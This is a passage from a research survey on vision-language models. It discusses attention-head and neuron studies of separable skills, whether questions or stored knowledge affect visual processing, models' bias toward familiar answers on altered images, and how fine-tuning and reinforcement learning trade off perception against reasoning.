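The studies so far mostly ranked heads by how much they contribute to one function. A head near the top of the list for counting may be just as important for judging positions. Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, instead select heads that contribute to one skill more than to others. Their five-step method, DISCO, covers four skills: counting objects, judging their positions, comparing their sizes and comparing their distances.

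1. For each question, they edit the picture so that the correct answer changes, for instance by changing the number of people. They also vary the answer format (such as "4 people" or "B") and the style of the picture (photograph, cartoon or oil painting).

2. They run the model on the original picture but replace one head's output with its output from the edited picture. The effect Δ is the resulting change in the score for the edited picture's answer minus the score for the original answer. If this difference rises from −4 to −1, Δ is 3.

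3. They multiply a head's average Δ by the proportion of questions on which Δ is positive. A head that matters only when the answer is a letter will get a low result. They then put the results for each skill on a common scale, which gives the contribution R(h, k) of head h to skill k.

4. A head qualifies for skill k if R(h, k) is above a minimum and is at least λ times its largest contribution to any other skill. A head that scores 2.4 for counting and 1.0 for position qualifies for counting when λ is 2 but not when it is 2.5.

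5. They try eleven values of λ from 0 to 5 and keep the one that gives the most separable set of heads.

To measure separability, Li and Li intervene on all the heads H_k selected for skill k. They either patch in outputs from the edited picture or erase the heads by setting their outputs to zero or partly reversing them. They count how often this changes the answer, then subtract the effect of intervening on random heads. If E(H_k, j) is the remaining effect on skill j, then

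Sep(H_k) = E(H_k, k) − max E(H_k, j), for j ≠ k.

If a set of counting heads changes 50 per cent of the counting answers beyond the random baseline, and at most 10 per cent of the answers for any other skill, it scores 40.

Li and Li also test whether the heads for two skills complement each other. "How many apples are to the left of the box?" requires both counting and position. If X(H) is the percentage of answers that erasing the set H makes wrong, and R_A and R_B are random sets that match H_A and H_B, composability is

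Comp = X(H_A ∪ H_B) − max{X(H_A ∪ R_B), X(H_B ∪ R_A)}.

Suppose erasing both sets of heads ruins 40 per cent of the answers, while erasing only one set, plus enough random heads to keep the total equal, ruins 30 or 25 per cent, depending on the set. The composability is then 10 (40 minus 30), so each set contributes something that the other does not.

### What DISCO found

The table gives separability on questions that need one skill, averaged over patching and erasing. The last row is the best average among three earlier methods, including the layer method of Shi and colleagues.

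| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 42.0 | 54.0 | 25.4 |
| Position | 24.0 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Size comparison | 20.1 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| Distance comparison | 27.6 | 42.6 | 19.0 |
| Average | 28.4 | 32.6 | 20.0 |
| Best earlier method | 3.6 | 14.2 | 6.3 |

Counting separates fairly well from the other skills in all three models, but position does not. When Li and Li erased the position heads in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, the separability was about −4, meaning that the erasure harmed some other skill more than it harmed position, relative to erasing random heads.

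Although the heads were chosen for being separable, they were evaluated on a different set of questions from the one used to choose them, so a split that fitted only the original questions should have failed. The random baseline used the same number of heads, from the same range of layers and at the same positions, which rules out the possibility that any damage of that size would have the same effect.

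Li and Li also tested the heads on questions that need two skills, which they had not used to select the heads. For these questions, separability is the effect of erasing the heads for the two relevant skills minus the effect of erasing the heads for the other two. Separability averaged 16.9 for Qwen2.5-VL, 21.8 for Qwen3-VL and 6.6 for Gemma-4, and composability averaged 6.3, 8.1 and 3.3 respectively. The selected heads therefore carry over to new tasks, but not to all of them. On questions that combine distance and size, separability was negative in every model. In Gemma-4, the layer method also had a higher average separability than DISCO.

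When Li and Li used a simpler selection rule, taking the 20 strongest heads for each skill in Qwen2.5-VL without considering the other skills, the average separability was −4.7. The heads that matter most for one skill evidently matter at least as much for another. DISCO finds specialised heads by skipping shared ones, so its results do not show that a skill as a whole has its own mechanism.

The answer format also made a large difference. Heads that Li and Li selected using answers such as "4 people" had a separability of 40.1 on questions with that format but 6.7 when the answer was a letter. Selecting heads using both formats gave 32.5 and 14.9, respectively. This is a reason to be cautious about CogVision, where the answer format varies with the function.

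All four skills are visual, so separating them, like separating the heads for locating and naming objects, does not show where reasoning begins.

### Separate neurons for kinds of reasoning

Better evidence about reasoning comes from text-only models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six such models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They tested them on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The models' average scores were similar across these four domains, from 81 per cent in physical reasoning to 85 per cent in language.

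Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the answer to that activation. For example, if a neuron's activation differs by 0.5 and each unit of activation changes the answer's score by 2, its importance is 1. They scored all the neurons in the feed-forward steps this way and kept the top 0.1 per cent for each task.

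These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent between tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks from different domains. Even related tasks therefore relied mostly on different neurons, but this gap was consistent in all six models. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, they largely recovered the four domains.

Disabling the top neurons for one task lowered the model's accuracy by 25.9 points on the other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

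| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss within the domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

These are double dissociations, and the similar average scores make it unlikely that one domain was just easier to damage. Shared vocabulary could still explain some of the pattern, since problems about feelings use different words from problems about materials. Han and colleagues controlled for the similarity of the prompts and also tested GPT-2, an early model that represents the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another.

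The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, although the language neurons also appeared in early ones. A study that disabled whole layers would have missed the separation, and the layer experiments on VLMs may have missed a similar one.

This result partly supports the two-part view, because it shows that training can produce separable functions in a transformer that nobody divided into parts. But if formal, physical and social reasoning can each fail separately, there may be no single reasoner for perception to be separate from, and a perceptual part might be just one of several.

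The study has no perceptual domain, so it can't show whether recognising objects would separate from reasoning in the same way. It also has no domain for recalling facts such as what herons eat. We also don't know whether such a model keeps this separation after further training on images.

### The missing double dissociation

None of these studies tests whether recognising a kind of object and reasoning about that kind can fail separately in one VLM, using tasks of matched difficulty. Li, Li and Zhou come close in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026). They swapped visual tokens in a base VLM, as Shi and colleagues did, and found that recognition depended mainly on the first third of the layers. They then skipped one layer at a time while the model solved written mathematics problems, and found that most of the drop in performance came from skipping layers in the last third.

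This looks like a double dissociation, but the two halves used different interventions. Swapping tokens gives a layer false information about the picture but leaves the layer working normally, while skipping a layer removes everything it does. So we can't tell whether skipping the late layers would also have damaged recognition. Competition mathematics is also much harder than saying whether a photograph contains a cat, and it doesn't involve identifying animals.

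A better experiment would use the same intervention to test perception and reasoning. The visual questions would compare photographs of birds, and the written questions would ask about facts such as diet. Every answer would be yes or no, so that the researcher would not mistake heads that produce a letter or a number for heads that perceive. The researcher would choose questions on which the intact model scores about 80 per cent in both sets, then find the heads and neurons that are important for each set. The researcher would remove each group in turn and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons.

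Suppose removing the visual components lowered the score on photographs to 55 per cent and left the written score at 79, while removing the components for written facts did the reverse. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so each removal would have destroyed most of one ability and almost none of the other. The researcher could then show the model a photograph and ask, "Does this bird eat fish?" On the two-part view, removing either set should make the model fail. If it still answered correctly without the components for written facts, it would have another way to get from the bird's appearance to its diet.

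## Whether the question or stored knowledge changes what the model sees

If a VLM can infer a bird's diet from its appearance, its stored knowledge or the question it is asked might also affect what it sees. A model that has learned that herons have two legs might miss a third leg in an altered photograph, and a question about fish might change which details of the bird the model takes in. The encapsulation test checks for such effects.

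### Encapsulation and the dispute about human vision

Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, sets out Fodor's 1983 account of encapsulation. A visual module can use signals from the eyes and information stored inside the module, but not the person's other beliefs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

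Encapsulation limits what can influence a process while it handles one input, but past experience can still shape the process. One of Fodor's own examples is that people can't help hearing speech in a language they know as sentences, even though they had to learn the language. In a VLM, the past experience is training, which changes the weights, whereas answering a question does not. An encoder trained on many captions about herons in water may recognise herons more easily when they stand in water. It is still encapsulated if it cannot use the question or the backbone's knowledge when it processes a given photograph.

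Psychologists disagree about how much of human vision is encapsulated. Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1999 that beliefs cannot affect early vision, though they can affect where people attend beforehand and what they conclude afterwards. In 2016 Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed many experiments that seemed to show beliefs or desires changing perception, and found none of them convincing. In some, people may have seen the same thing but judged or remembered it differently. In others, they may have attended to something else or guessed what the experimenter wanted.

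Gary Lupyan has replied that attention is one way knowledge changes perception, so it cannot be an alternative explanation. Attending to a kind of object can alter visual processing even when the eyes do not move. Defenders of this view also cite black-and-white pictures that look like meaningless blotches until someone says what they show.

Müller argues for encapsulation on the grounds that an infant has to see something before it can form beliefs about the world, so some visual processing must work without those beliefs. That is plausible, but an adult's beliefs could still affect the same processing. Fodor accepted that knowledge affects perception as a whole and denied only that it affects processing inside the modules. The dispute is therefore partly about where the visual module ends, which is also unclear in a VLM.

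### What the order of the tokens guarantees

For some parts of a VLM, the architecture settles the matter. Let hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ be the vector at position i after layer l of the backbone. Under the usual one-way attention, called a causal mask, each new vector depends only on its own position and earlier ones:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = F(h₁⁽ˡ⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

Suppose the heron's 196 visual tokens come first and the question starts at position 197. In each layer, the vector at position 196 depends only on positions 1 to 196 in the layer below. The question therefore cannot change the visual tokens' vectors in any of the 32 layers. This also holds for the linear-attention layers of Qwen3.5-9B, because their running summary contains only earlier positions.

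If the question comes before the image, the backbone can use it when processing every visual token. The encoder's output stays the same, but the backbone could process the bill differently after a question about fish. General instructions and earlier messages often come before an image too, so the backbone rarely processes visual tokens independently of all text.

Some designs use the question in other ways. In PaliGemma, an open model that Google released in 2024, the image and the prompt can attend to each other, and only the answer follows the causal rule. The question can therefore affect the visual tokens even when it comes after the image. InstructBLIP, from 2023, brings in the question before the backbone. A small transformer receives the question and uses 32 learned vectors to collect information from the image encoder's output. Those vectors could therefore carry more about the bill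 for one question and more about the water for another.

The table shows whether the question can affect the image's vectors at each stage.

| Design | Encoder's output | Input to the backbone | Visual tokens inside the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, image first | No | No | No |
| Causal mask, question first | No | No | Yes |
| PaliGemma | No | No | Yes |
| InstructBLIP | No | Yes | Yes |

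Each "Yes" means that influence is possible, though training may not have taught the model to use the connection. Each "No" rules out influence on the visual tokens, but not at other positions. If the backbone finishes recognising the bird at the positions of the question or the answer, the question can influence that step in any of these designs.

A researcher could use the order of the tokens to find out where text affects a model's processing of an image. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a grey bird that could be a heron or a crane, and the sentence "This bird is nesting in a tree" makes the model more likely to answer "heron". If the sentence comes after the image in a model with a causal mask, it can't have changed the visual tokens, so it must have influenced a later step. If the sentence comes first, the researcher can probe the visual tokens to see whether it made them more like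 those of a heron.

### Three-legged birds and four-striped shoes

Stored knowledge is harder to isolate than a question, because it is in the weights of both the encoder and the backbone. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested the effect of stored knowledge with pictures that contradict it. They added a leg to 91 animals, changed logos such as Adidas's three stripes, and altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. They also drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

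The five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. The table gives their average results on the test images, in per cent, and those of GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested later. A "familiar answer" would be right for the usual version of the object or, in the grids, for the surrounding pattern.

| Images | Five models, correct | Five models, familiar answer | GPT-5, correct |
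|---|---|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1 | 94.1 | 4.8 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 93.0 | 15.0 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 88.9 | 25.8 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 67.9 | 84.7 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 93.5 | 18.2 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 43.5 | 18.2 |
| Average | 17.1 | 75.7 | 30.7 |

The five models' average of 17.1 per cent slightly overstates their performance because it includes the illusions. These had yes-or-no questions and included unaltered versions, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4 per cent. The grids test something else, because no model could have learned their patterns from the internet.

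Knowing that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal does not stop people from seeing them as unequal. Most of the five models, by contrast, gave the answer they had learned even when the picture contradicted it. When Vo and colleagues altered the illusions so that the textbook answer was wrong, the models were right only 23.7 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, and did better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

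People could make out the altered animals easily with enough time. Among 78 participants, those who saw each picture for two seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 93.8 per cent of the time, while those who saw it for 0.2 seconds were right half the time. People who see a picture briefly may therefore also rely on what they expect, though the experiment can't show whether they saw the usual number of legs or only reported it.

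### Newer models and a wider range of objects

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of error in 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The test used 554 pairs of pictures, each showing a normal object and a version with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. With four options to choose from, the models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on the altered ones, behind the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1).

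The models gave the usual count in 77 per cent of their mistakes, whereas bad counting alone should have spread the mistakes over several numbers. They gave the usual count more often when the picture had fewer parts than usual (64 to 67 per cent of the time) than when it had more (22 to 36 per cent).

These scores are much higher than those of the 2025 models, but the two tests used different pictures, so the comparison doesn't measure progress. The studies also found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that the larger models in two open families gave the familiar answer more often than the smaller ones. Alzahrani and colleagues found the reverse in every open family they tested except Gemma 3.

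When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the questions, such as "parrot", with general words such as "animal", accuracy hardly changed. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the knowledge behind the errors must come from the vision side, because the encoder could identify the parrot and the backbone could then recall, from text, how many legs parrots have. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In any of these models that received the image first under a causal mask, the warning could not have affected the visual tokens, so the improvement must have begun later in processing.

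Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the object therefore seems to cause some of the errors. In most of these pictures, however, the models presumably still recognised the kind of object and were wrong about one of its parts. The results suggest that recognising the kind of object affects what a model reports about the details, but leave open whether knowledge also affects recognition of the kind.

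### Whether the error lies in seeing or in answering

A VLM that reports two legs on a three-legged heron may have lost the third leg during visual processing, or it may have kept that information but answered from stored knowledge of herons. To find out which, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, with a SigLIP encoder and a backbone of 0.5 billion weights. The probes had to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, or four rectangles from five. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, where chance is 50.

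| | Animals' legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before the projector | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the backbone's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answers | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4 per cent of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides that information with stored knowledge. The probe's high accuracy on the last layer suggests that little of the information is lost before that layer.

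However, rectangles have no usual number, and the model still did poorly on them although the probes were almost perfect. It evidently has trouble using information about number even when no stored fact competes with it. An image generator had also made the five-legged animals by adding a leg, so the animal probes may have learned to detect traces of editing, which could be easier than counting legs. A fair control would include four-legged animals with an edit somewhere else, such as a longer tail.

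Measuring at both the visual tokens and the position that produces the answer would separate the possible errors better. A researcher could train a probe for number on unfamiliar objects, so that it learns nothing about birds, and apply it to the three-legged heron. If the probe finds two legs at the visual tokens, the error is in perception. If it finds three there but never at the answer position, the count did not reach that position. If it finds three at the answer position in a middle layer and two in a later layer, the model has overridden the correct count. The probe might fail on birds for other reasons, so the researcher should also patch the vectors at each place and check whether the answer changes.

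Alzahrani and colleagues report evidence that some of the information fails to reach the models' answers. The models' activations contained some of the information needed for a correct count, but the models attended less to the relevant parts when they gave the familiar answer. Strengthening this attention reduced the errors, so weak attention is probably one of their causes.

### The argument for reasoning within perception

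Other researchers think that visual information is lost before the backbone can use it, because the encoder has to process the picture without knowing what the question will be. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, argue as follows:

1. The encoder turns the image into vectors once, without access to the question.
2. Its training and the projector favour what people can easily put into words, such as the kind of object, over exact shapes and spatial relations.
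3. Reasoning begins only after this loss, so more reasoning in text cannot recover the missing details.
4. Models should therefore be able to reason during visual processing and go back to the image as needed.

They support the third step with a mathematical bound. Let z* be an ideal visual representation for the task, z the encoder's output, and z̃ the best reconstruction of z from the projector's output. Then

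‖z* − z̃‖ ≤ ‖z* − z‖ + ‖z − z̃‖.

The first term on the right is what the encoder misses, and the second is what the projector loses. Gao and colleagues argue that the second is greater than zero because the projector moves images with the same meaning but different geometry closer together. But this loses information only if different inputs become indistinguishable, and Gao and colleagues assume that happens without measuring it. If a projector shrinks the distance between two images from 10 to 0.1, a later layer can multiply it by 100 and recover the difference, provided noise does not hide it. The projector also outputs continuous vectors, not words, and the backbone can use them again for every word it writes.

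Gao and colleagues created the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images showing words made up of small pictures, distorted three-dimensional letters, characters in coloured dots, and fused Chinese characters. For one image of a castle, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "castle" instead of giving the hidden word. None of the 15 models averaged more than 0.4 per cent, even when one correct answer in 32 attempts counted as a success.

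Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the tasks. The table shows the percentage correct on the first attempt.

| Part trained | Hidden words | Distorted letters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Projector only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Backbone only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| All | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

This is good evidence that the original encoder did not provide what the tasks required in a usable form. It is also evidence that the projector and the order of processing were not the problem, because training only the encoder was enough for the same projector and backbone to answer most questions correctly, and the encoder still ran once, without the question. But the encoder did not need the question, because each task always required the same information. Gao and colleagues add that the improvement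 did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style, so the encoder may have learned these particular tasks instead of a general ability.

They consider the objection that larger models will solve the problem, and reply that Qwen2.5-VL did no better with 72 billion weights than with 7 billion. They partly accept the objection that better encoders would be enough, but point to the failure to generalise. They answer the objection that separate modules make a system easier to understand by saying that biological vision does not keep perception and reasoning apart. Pylyshyn, Firestone and Scholl dispute that claim for early vision.

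They also respond to the objection that the tasks are artificial by saying that failure on the distorted letters predicts failure in real three-dimensional scenes, but they did not test this. Their claim is narrower than the title suggests, because they accept that encoding an image once works well for captions and questions about general content. They expect the encoding to preserve what kind of object an image shows, so even if they are right about geometry, a VLM could recognise a heron or a bus without reasoning during perception.

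### Looking again while reasoning

Some models can already look at an image again. When o4-mini has access to tools, it can write code that crops or enlarges part of a picture. The encoder then processes the result as a new image, and the new visual tokens go at the end of the sequence.

Choosing a crop leaves the encoder encapsulated. Pylyshyn treated a shift of attention before visual processing as a change in the input, and a crop is an even clearer case because the encoder receives different pixels. In the backbone, however, the crop's visual tokens come after the question and everything the model has written so far, so under a causal mask they can attend to both. Even if the backbone processed the first image of the heron independently of the question, it can use the question when it processes the crop.

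Gao and colleagues don't regard this as reasoning within perception, because the model still reasons in text and only receives the tool's output. But some of their results suggest that a simple tool could help. Shrinking the hidden-word images raised accuracy, perhaps because each large letter then covered fewer patches. A model that viewed the image at several sizes might read the word without any change to its architecture.

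In the tests by Vo and colleagues, tools helped only a little overall. On the largest versions of the images, o4-mini scored 23.2 per cent without tools and 25.1 per cent with them. It used them on 29.7 per cent of the questions, and on those it scored 51.6 per cent. The 51.6 per cent may overstate the benefit, because o4-mini chose when to use the tools and may have used them on easier questions. On questions about animals' legs, it scored 8.3 per cent even when it used them.

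Models trained to point at objects did much better. Molmo-7B-D, an open model that can give the coordinates of each object it counts, scored 45.8 per cent on the animals, and 82.8 per cent when it pointed. Pointing requires a separate location for every leg, so the model can't get the number just by recalling that dogs have four. This suggests that some VLMs can find the extra leg if they have been trained to look for each one. Telling general-purpose models to locate the parts before counting them did not significantly improve their accuracy.

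In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that drew attention to what is usually true, then crops and enlarged views of the altered part of an image, so the models didn't have to choose where to look. Without these views, GPT-5's accuracy was 78.3 per cent on original pictures and 46.7 per cent on altered ones. The views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse, so looking in the wrong place can't fully explain those open models' errors.

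None of these experiments shows whether the question changes how the backbone processes a crop. A researcher could give a model the same crop of a three-legged heron with the question before it in one run and after it in another, then probe the crop's visual tokens for the number of legs. If the third leg were easier to detect when the question came first, the question would have changed how the backbone processed the crop. If there were no difference, the question might still affect which part of the picture the model enlarges.

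## What fine-tuning changes in perception and in reasoning

Fine-tuning has a lasting effect on a VLM, unlike asking a question or cropping an image. Training the encoder, projector and backbone together could make their roles less distinct, or it could make each network better at its original role. A higher score could result from either, so to tell which happened, researchers have to control which weights change or score perception and reasoning separately.

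### Freezing or training the encoder

If a VLM works equally well with a frozen encoder, the encoder does not have to change for the backbone to use it. Early comparisons disagreed about whether updating the encoder helps. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024) used LLaVA-1.5's training data and found that updating the encoder lowered scores on almost all benchmarks, most of all on locating objects. *Cambrian-1* (2024) paired each of 23 vision models with the same seven-billion-parameter backbone and found that updating the encoder raised scores on every group of benchmarks except those that test knowledge, where it made little difference.

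The benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement, since none in *Cambrian-1* required an object's coordinates. *Prismatic VLMs* suggests that learning to write text may not encourage an encoder to keep fine spatial detail. For example, the caption "a heron by a lake" is correct wherever the heron stands in the picture. *Cambrian-1* also trained the projector on 1.2 million examples, about twice as many as LLaVA-1.5 uses, before it updated the encoder.

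In newer studies, the benefit of training the encoder seems to depend on whether it already provides what the task needs. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained three VLMs to control robots. Freezing the encoder lowered the largest model's score on one benchmark from 46.75 to 25.50, perhaps because the encoder had not learned to process scenes like those a robot sees. *EmbeddingGemma 2* reports that training the Gemma 4 encoder greatly improved the vectors its model produces for multimodal tasks. *GranViT* (2025), by contrast, found no significant gain from further training an encoder that had already learned to extract fine detail in an earlier stage.

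*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) compared small trainable additions to the backbone's weights alone with additions to both networks' weights. Scores did not differ significantly for any of the three models on either dataset. The paper concludes that fine-tuning improved the language model's reasoning, not the extraction of visual features. But the result shows only that changing the backbone was enough, and the backbone may have improved at visual processing too.

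The scores also don't show what an encoder learns when updating it helps. A researcher could test this by training probes on the encoder's vectors, before and after the update, to predict the diets of birds that look alike but eat different things. If the probes could predict an unfamiliar species' diet from the updated encoder's vectors but not from the original's, the encoder would have learned more than how birds look.

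### Training the backbone to name kinds

The most direct evidence about object kinds comes from training the other network. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* improved a LLaVA-style model one step at a time and tested each version on everyday objects, flowers, pets and food. Every question offered five names, and the wrong ones were the names a CLIP model scored as most similar to the picture. The table compares accuracy on these questions with the average score on three general tests, both in per cent.

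| Change, added to those above it | Naming kinds | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks, no caption training | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Projector trained on captions | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Better backbone (Qwen2) | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Better encoder (DFN-CLIP) | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Backbone also trained on captions | 73.4 | 49.9 |

The better encoder helped mainly with naming kinds of objects, as expected if the encoder does the perceiving. But training the backbone on captions had the same effect, even though the encoder didn't change. If the boundary between perception and reasoning is at the projector, this training must have improved the reasoner, yet general scores barely moved. The backbone may have become better at distinguishing similar kinds, or it may have learned which names go with distinctions the encoder already made. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work found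 that VLMs often fail to name objects that their encoders can tell apart.

The contributions of the encoder and the language model also depended on each other. Without caption training, the better encoder raised accuracy on kinds by 5.4 points with Qwen2 but by only 0.1 with Vicuna, the original backbone. After the projector was trained on captions, the gains were 5.0 points with Qwen2 and 3.3 with Vicuna. Much of the dependence may therefore have come from a poor connection between the two networks rather than from the networks sharing work.

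Most of a model's knowledge of kinds seems to come from pretraining, the earlier and larger stage. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 87.9 per cent on the same questions. Its pretrained version, fine-tuned on LLaVA's instructions instead of Qwen's own two million examples, still scored 85.5 per cent.

### Scoring perception and reasoning separately

General benchmarks mix perception with reasoning, so it is hard to tell which one training has improved. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, built two puzzles on which perception and reasoning can be scored separately. In graph colouring, the model sees a picture of seven to nine points, some joined by lines, and has to colour the points so that no two joined points match, using as few colours as possible. The other puzzle is Sudoku with the given numbers handwritten.

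A short text can contain everything in the picture that matters: a list of the joined points for a graph, or the partly filled grid for a Sudoku. The model first writes this description and then works out a solution. Wu and colleagues measure three things:

- Perception accuracy is the share of descriptions that match the correct one exactly.
- Reasoning accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves when the researchers replace its description with the correct one.
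- End-to-end accuracy is the share it solves with its own description.

The model is given the correct description. Checking its reasoning against its own description would have been simpler, but it could then score well by writing descriptions that are easy to reason from. The model can still see the picture, so it could also use that while reasoning.

Wu and colleagues trained the two-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Both started near zero on perception and reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked examples, raised reasoning accuracy on Sudoku by 43.6 points in Qwen3-VL and 44.8 in InternVL3.5. Perception accuracy rose by 9.8 points in Qwen3-VL and 0.2 in InternVL3.5. InternVL3.5 had learned to solve many of the puzzles but could almost never copy one down correctly, and its end-to-end accuracy was 0.8 per cent.

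### Why supervised training favours reasoning

The worked examples contained far more reasoning than description. Only 2.2 per cent of the tokens in the graph examples and 2.5 per cent in the Sudoku examples belonged to the description. If L_p is the total error on a description of |p| tokens, and L_r is the total error on |r| tokens of reasoning, standard training minimizes

L = (L_p + L_r) / (|p| + |r|).

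Every token counts equally, so the description has little influence. For Qwen3-VL on graphs, it contributed 1.3 per cent of the error that training tried to reduce. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged the two parts separately and chose a weight λ for the description:

L_λ = λ L_p/|p| + (1 − λ) L_r/|r|

The description contains 2.5 per cent of the tokens, so standard training is equivalent to a λ of 0.025. Setting λ to 0.2 gives the description eight times as much weight. The table gives end-to-end accuracy in per cent for standard training, the best of five fixed weights, and a method that adjusts the weight automatically during training.

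| Training | Graphs, Qwen3-VL | Graphs, InternVL3.5 | Sudoku, Qwen3-VL | Sudoku, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Best fixed weight | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Automatic weight | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

Reweighting added 10.0 to 13.8 points with a fixed weight and up to 18.2 with the automatic one. This is strong evidence that the models hadn't learned to read the pictures well enough because training gave that skill so little weight. The benefit was smaller outside the puzzles. In Qwen3-VL, the automatic weight added 3.3 points on a test of visual hallucination and 1.3 on a test of academic questions, and made no difference on geometry and other maths problems with pictures.

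A larger λ, the training weight on perception, improved perception but weakened reasoning, and intermediate values gave the best results. The weights on perception and reasoning add up to 1, so a larger λ also reduces the training signal for reasoning. Two separate networks trained with plain gradient descent would show the same trade-off, so it doesn't by itself show that the two abilities compete for the same components.

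### Why reinforcement learning favours reasoning too

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each puzzle, and training makes the successful ones (here, those with a correct final solution) more likely. Reinforcement learning also improved reasoning more than perception in both models and on both puzzles. Giving the description's tokens more weight did not help. For Qwen3-VL on graphs, a λ of 0.5 lowered perception accuracy from 22.6 to 2.2 per cent.

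Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the reward. If the model describes a graph correctly but colours it wrongly, the attempt gets no reward, so training discourages the correct description along with the wrong colouring. Across 2,500 attempts for each model and puzzle, reward had a correlation of 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception and 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning.

That comparison is not entirely fair to perception, because the measure of reasoning partly depends on it. The researchers judged reasoning here against the only description each attempt had, which was the model's own. If the model misreads a digit, the Sudoku may have no solution, and then even a perfect reasoner would fail.

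Changing the reward was a better test. Wu and colleagues replaced the original reward, a, with

R = α a_p + (1 − α) a,

where a_p is 1 if the description is exactly right and 0 otherwise. With the best α above zero, end-to-end accuracy on graphs rose by 3.6 points in Qwen3-VL and 2.0 in InternVL3.5. On Sudoku it rose by 6.0 points in Qwen3-VL and fell by 1.6 in InternVL3.5. These are mostly single runs. Five repeats of one Sudoku setting averaged 54.7 per cent, against 50.6 for the single run with the original reward, so a typical gain there may be nearer four points than six.

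Most photographs have no complete and correct description to compare with the model's. When another model, Gemini 3 Flash, supplied the descriptions for the graph puzzles, Qwen3-VL gained 2.2 points instead of 3.6.

### Whether the two stages fail independently

If perception and reasoning were separate stages that failed independently, the chance of solving a puzzle would be the chance of describing it correctly times the chance of solving it from a correct description. Wu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their figures allow it. After standard reinforcement learning on graphs, Qwen3-VL had a perception accuracy of 22.6 per cent and a reasoning accuracy of 31.0 per cent. The product is

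0.226 × 0.310 ≈ 0.070,

or about 7 per cent. The actual end-to-end accuracy was 18.8 per cent. Of the 500 test graphs, the model solved 94, not the expected 35.

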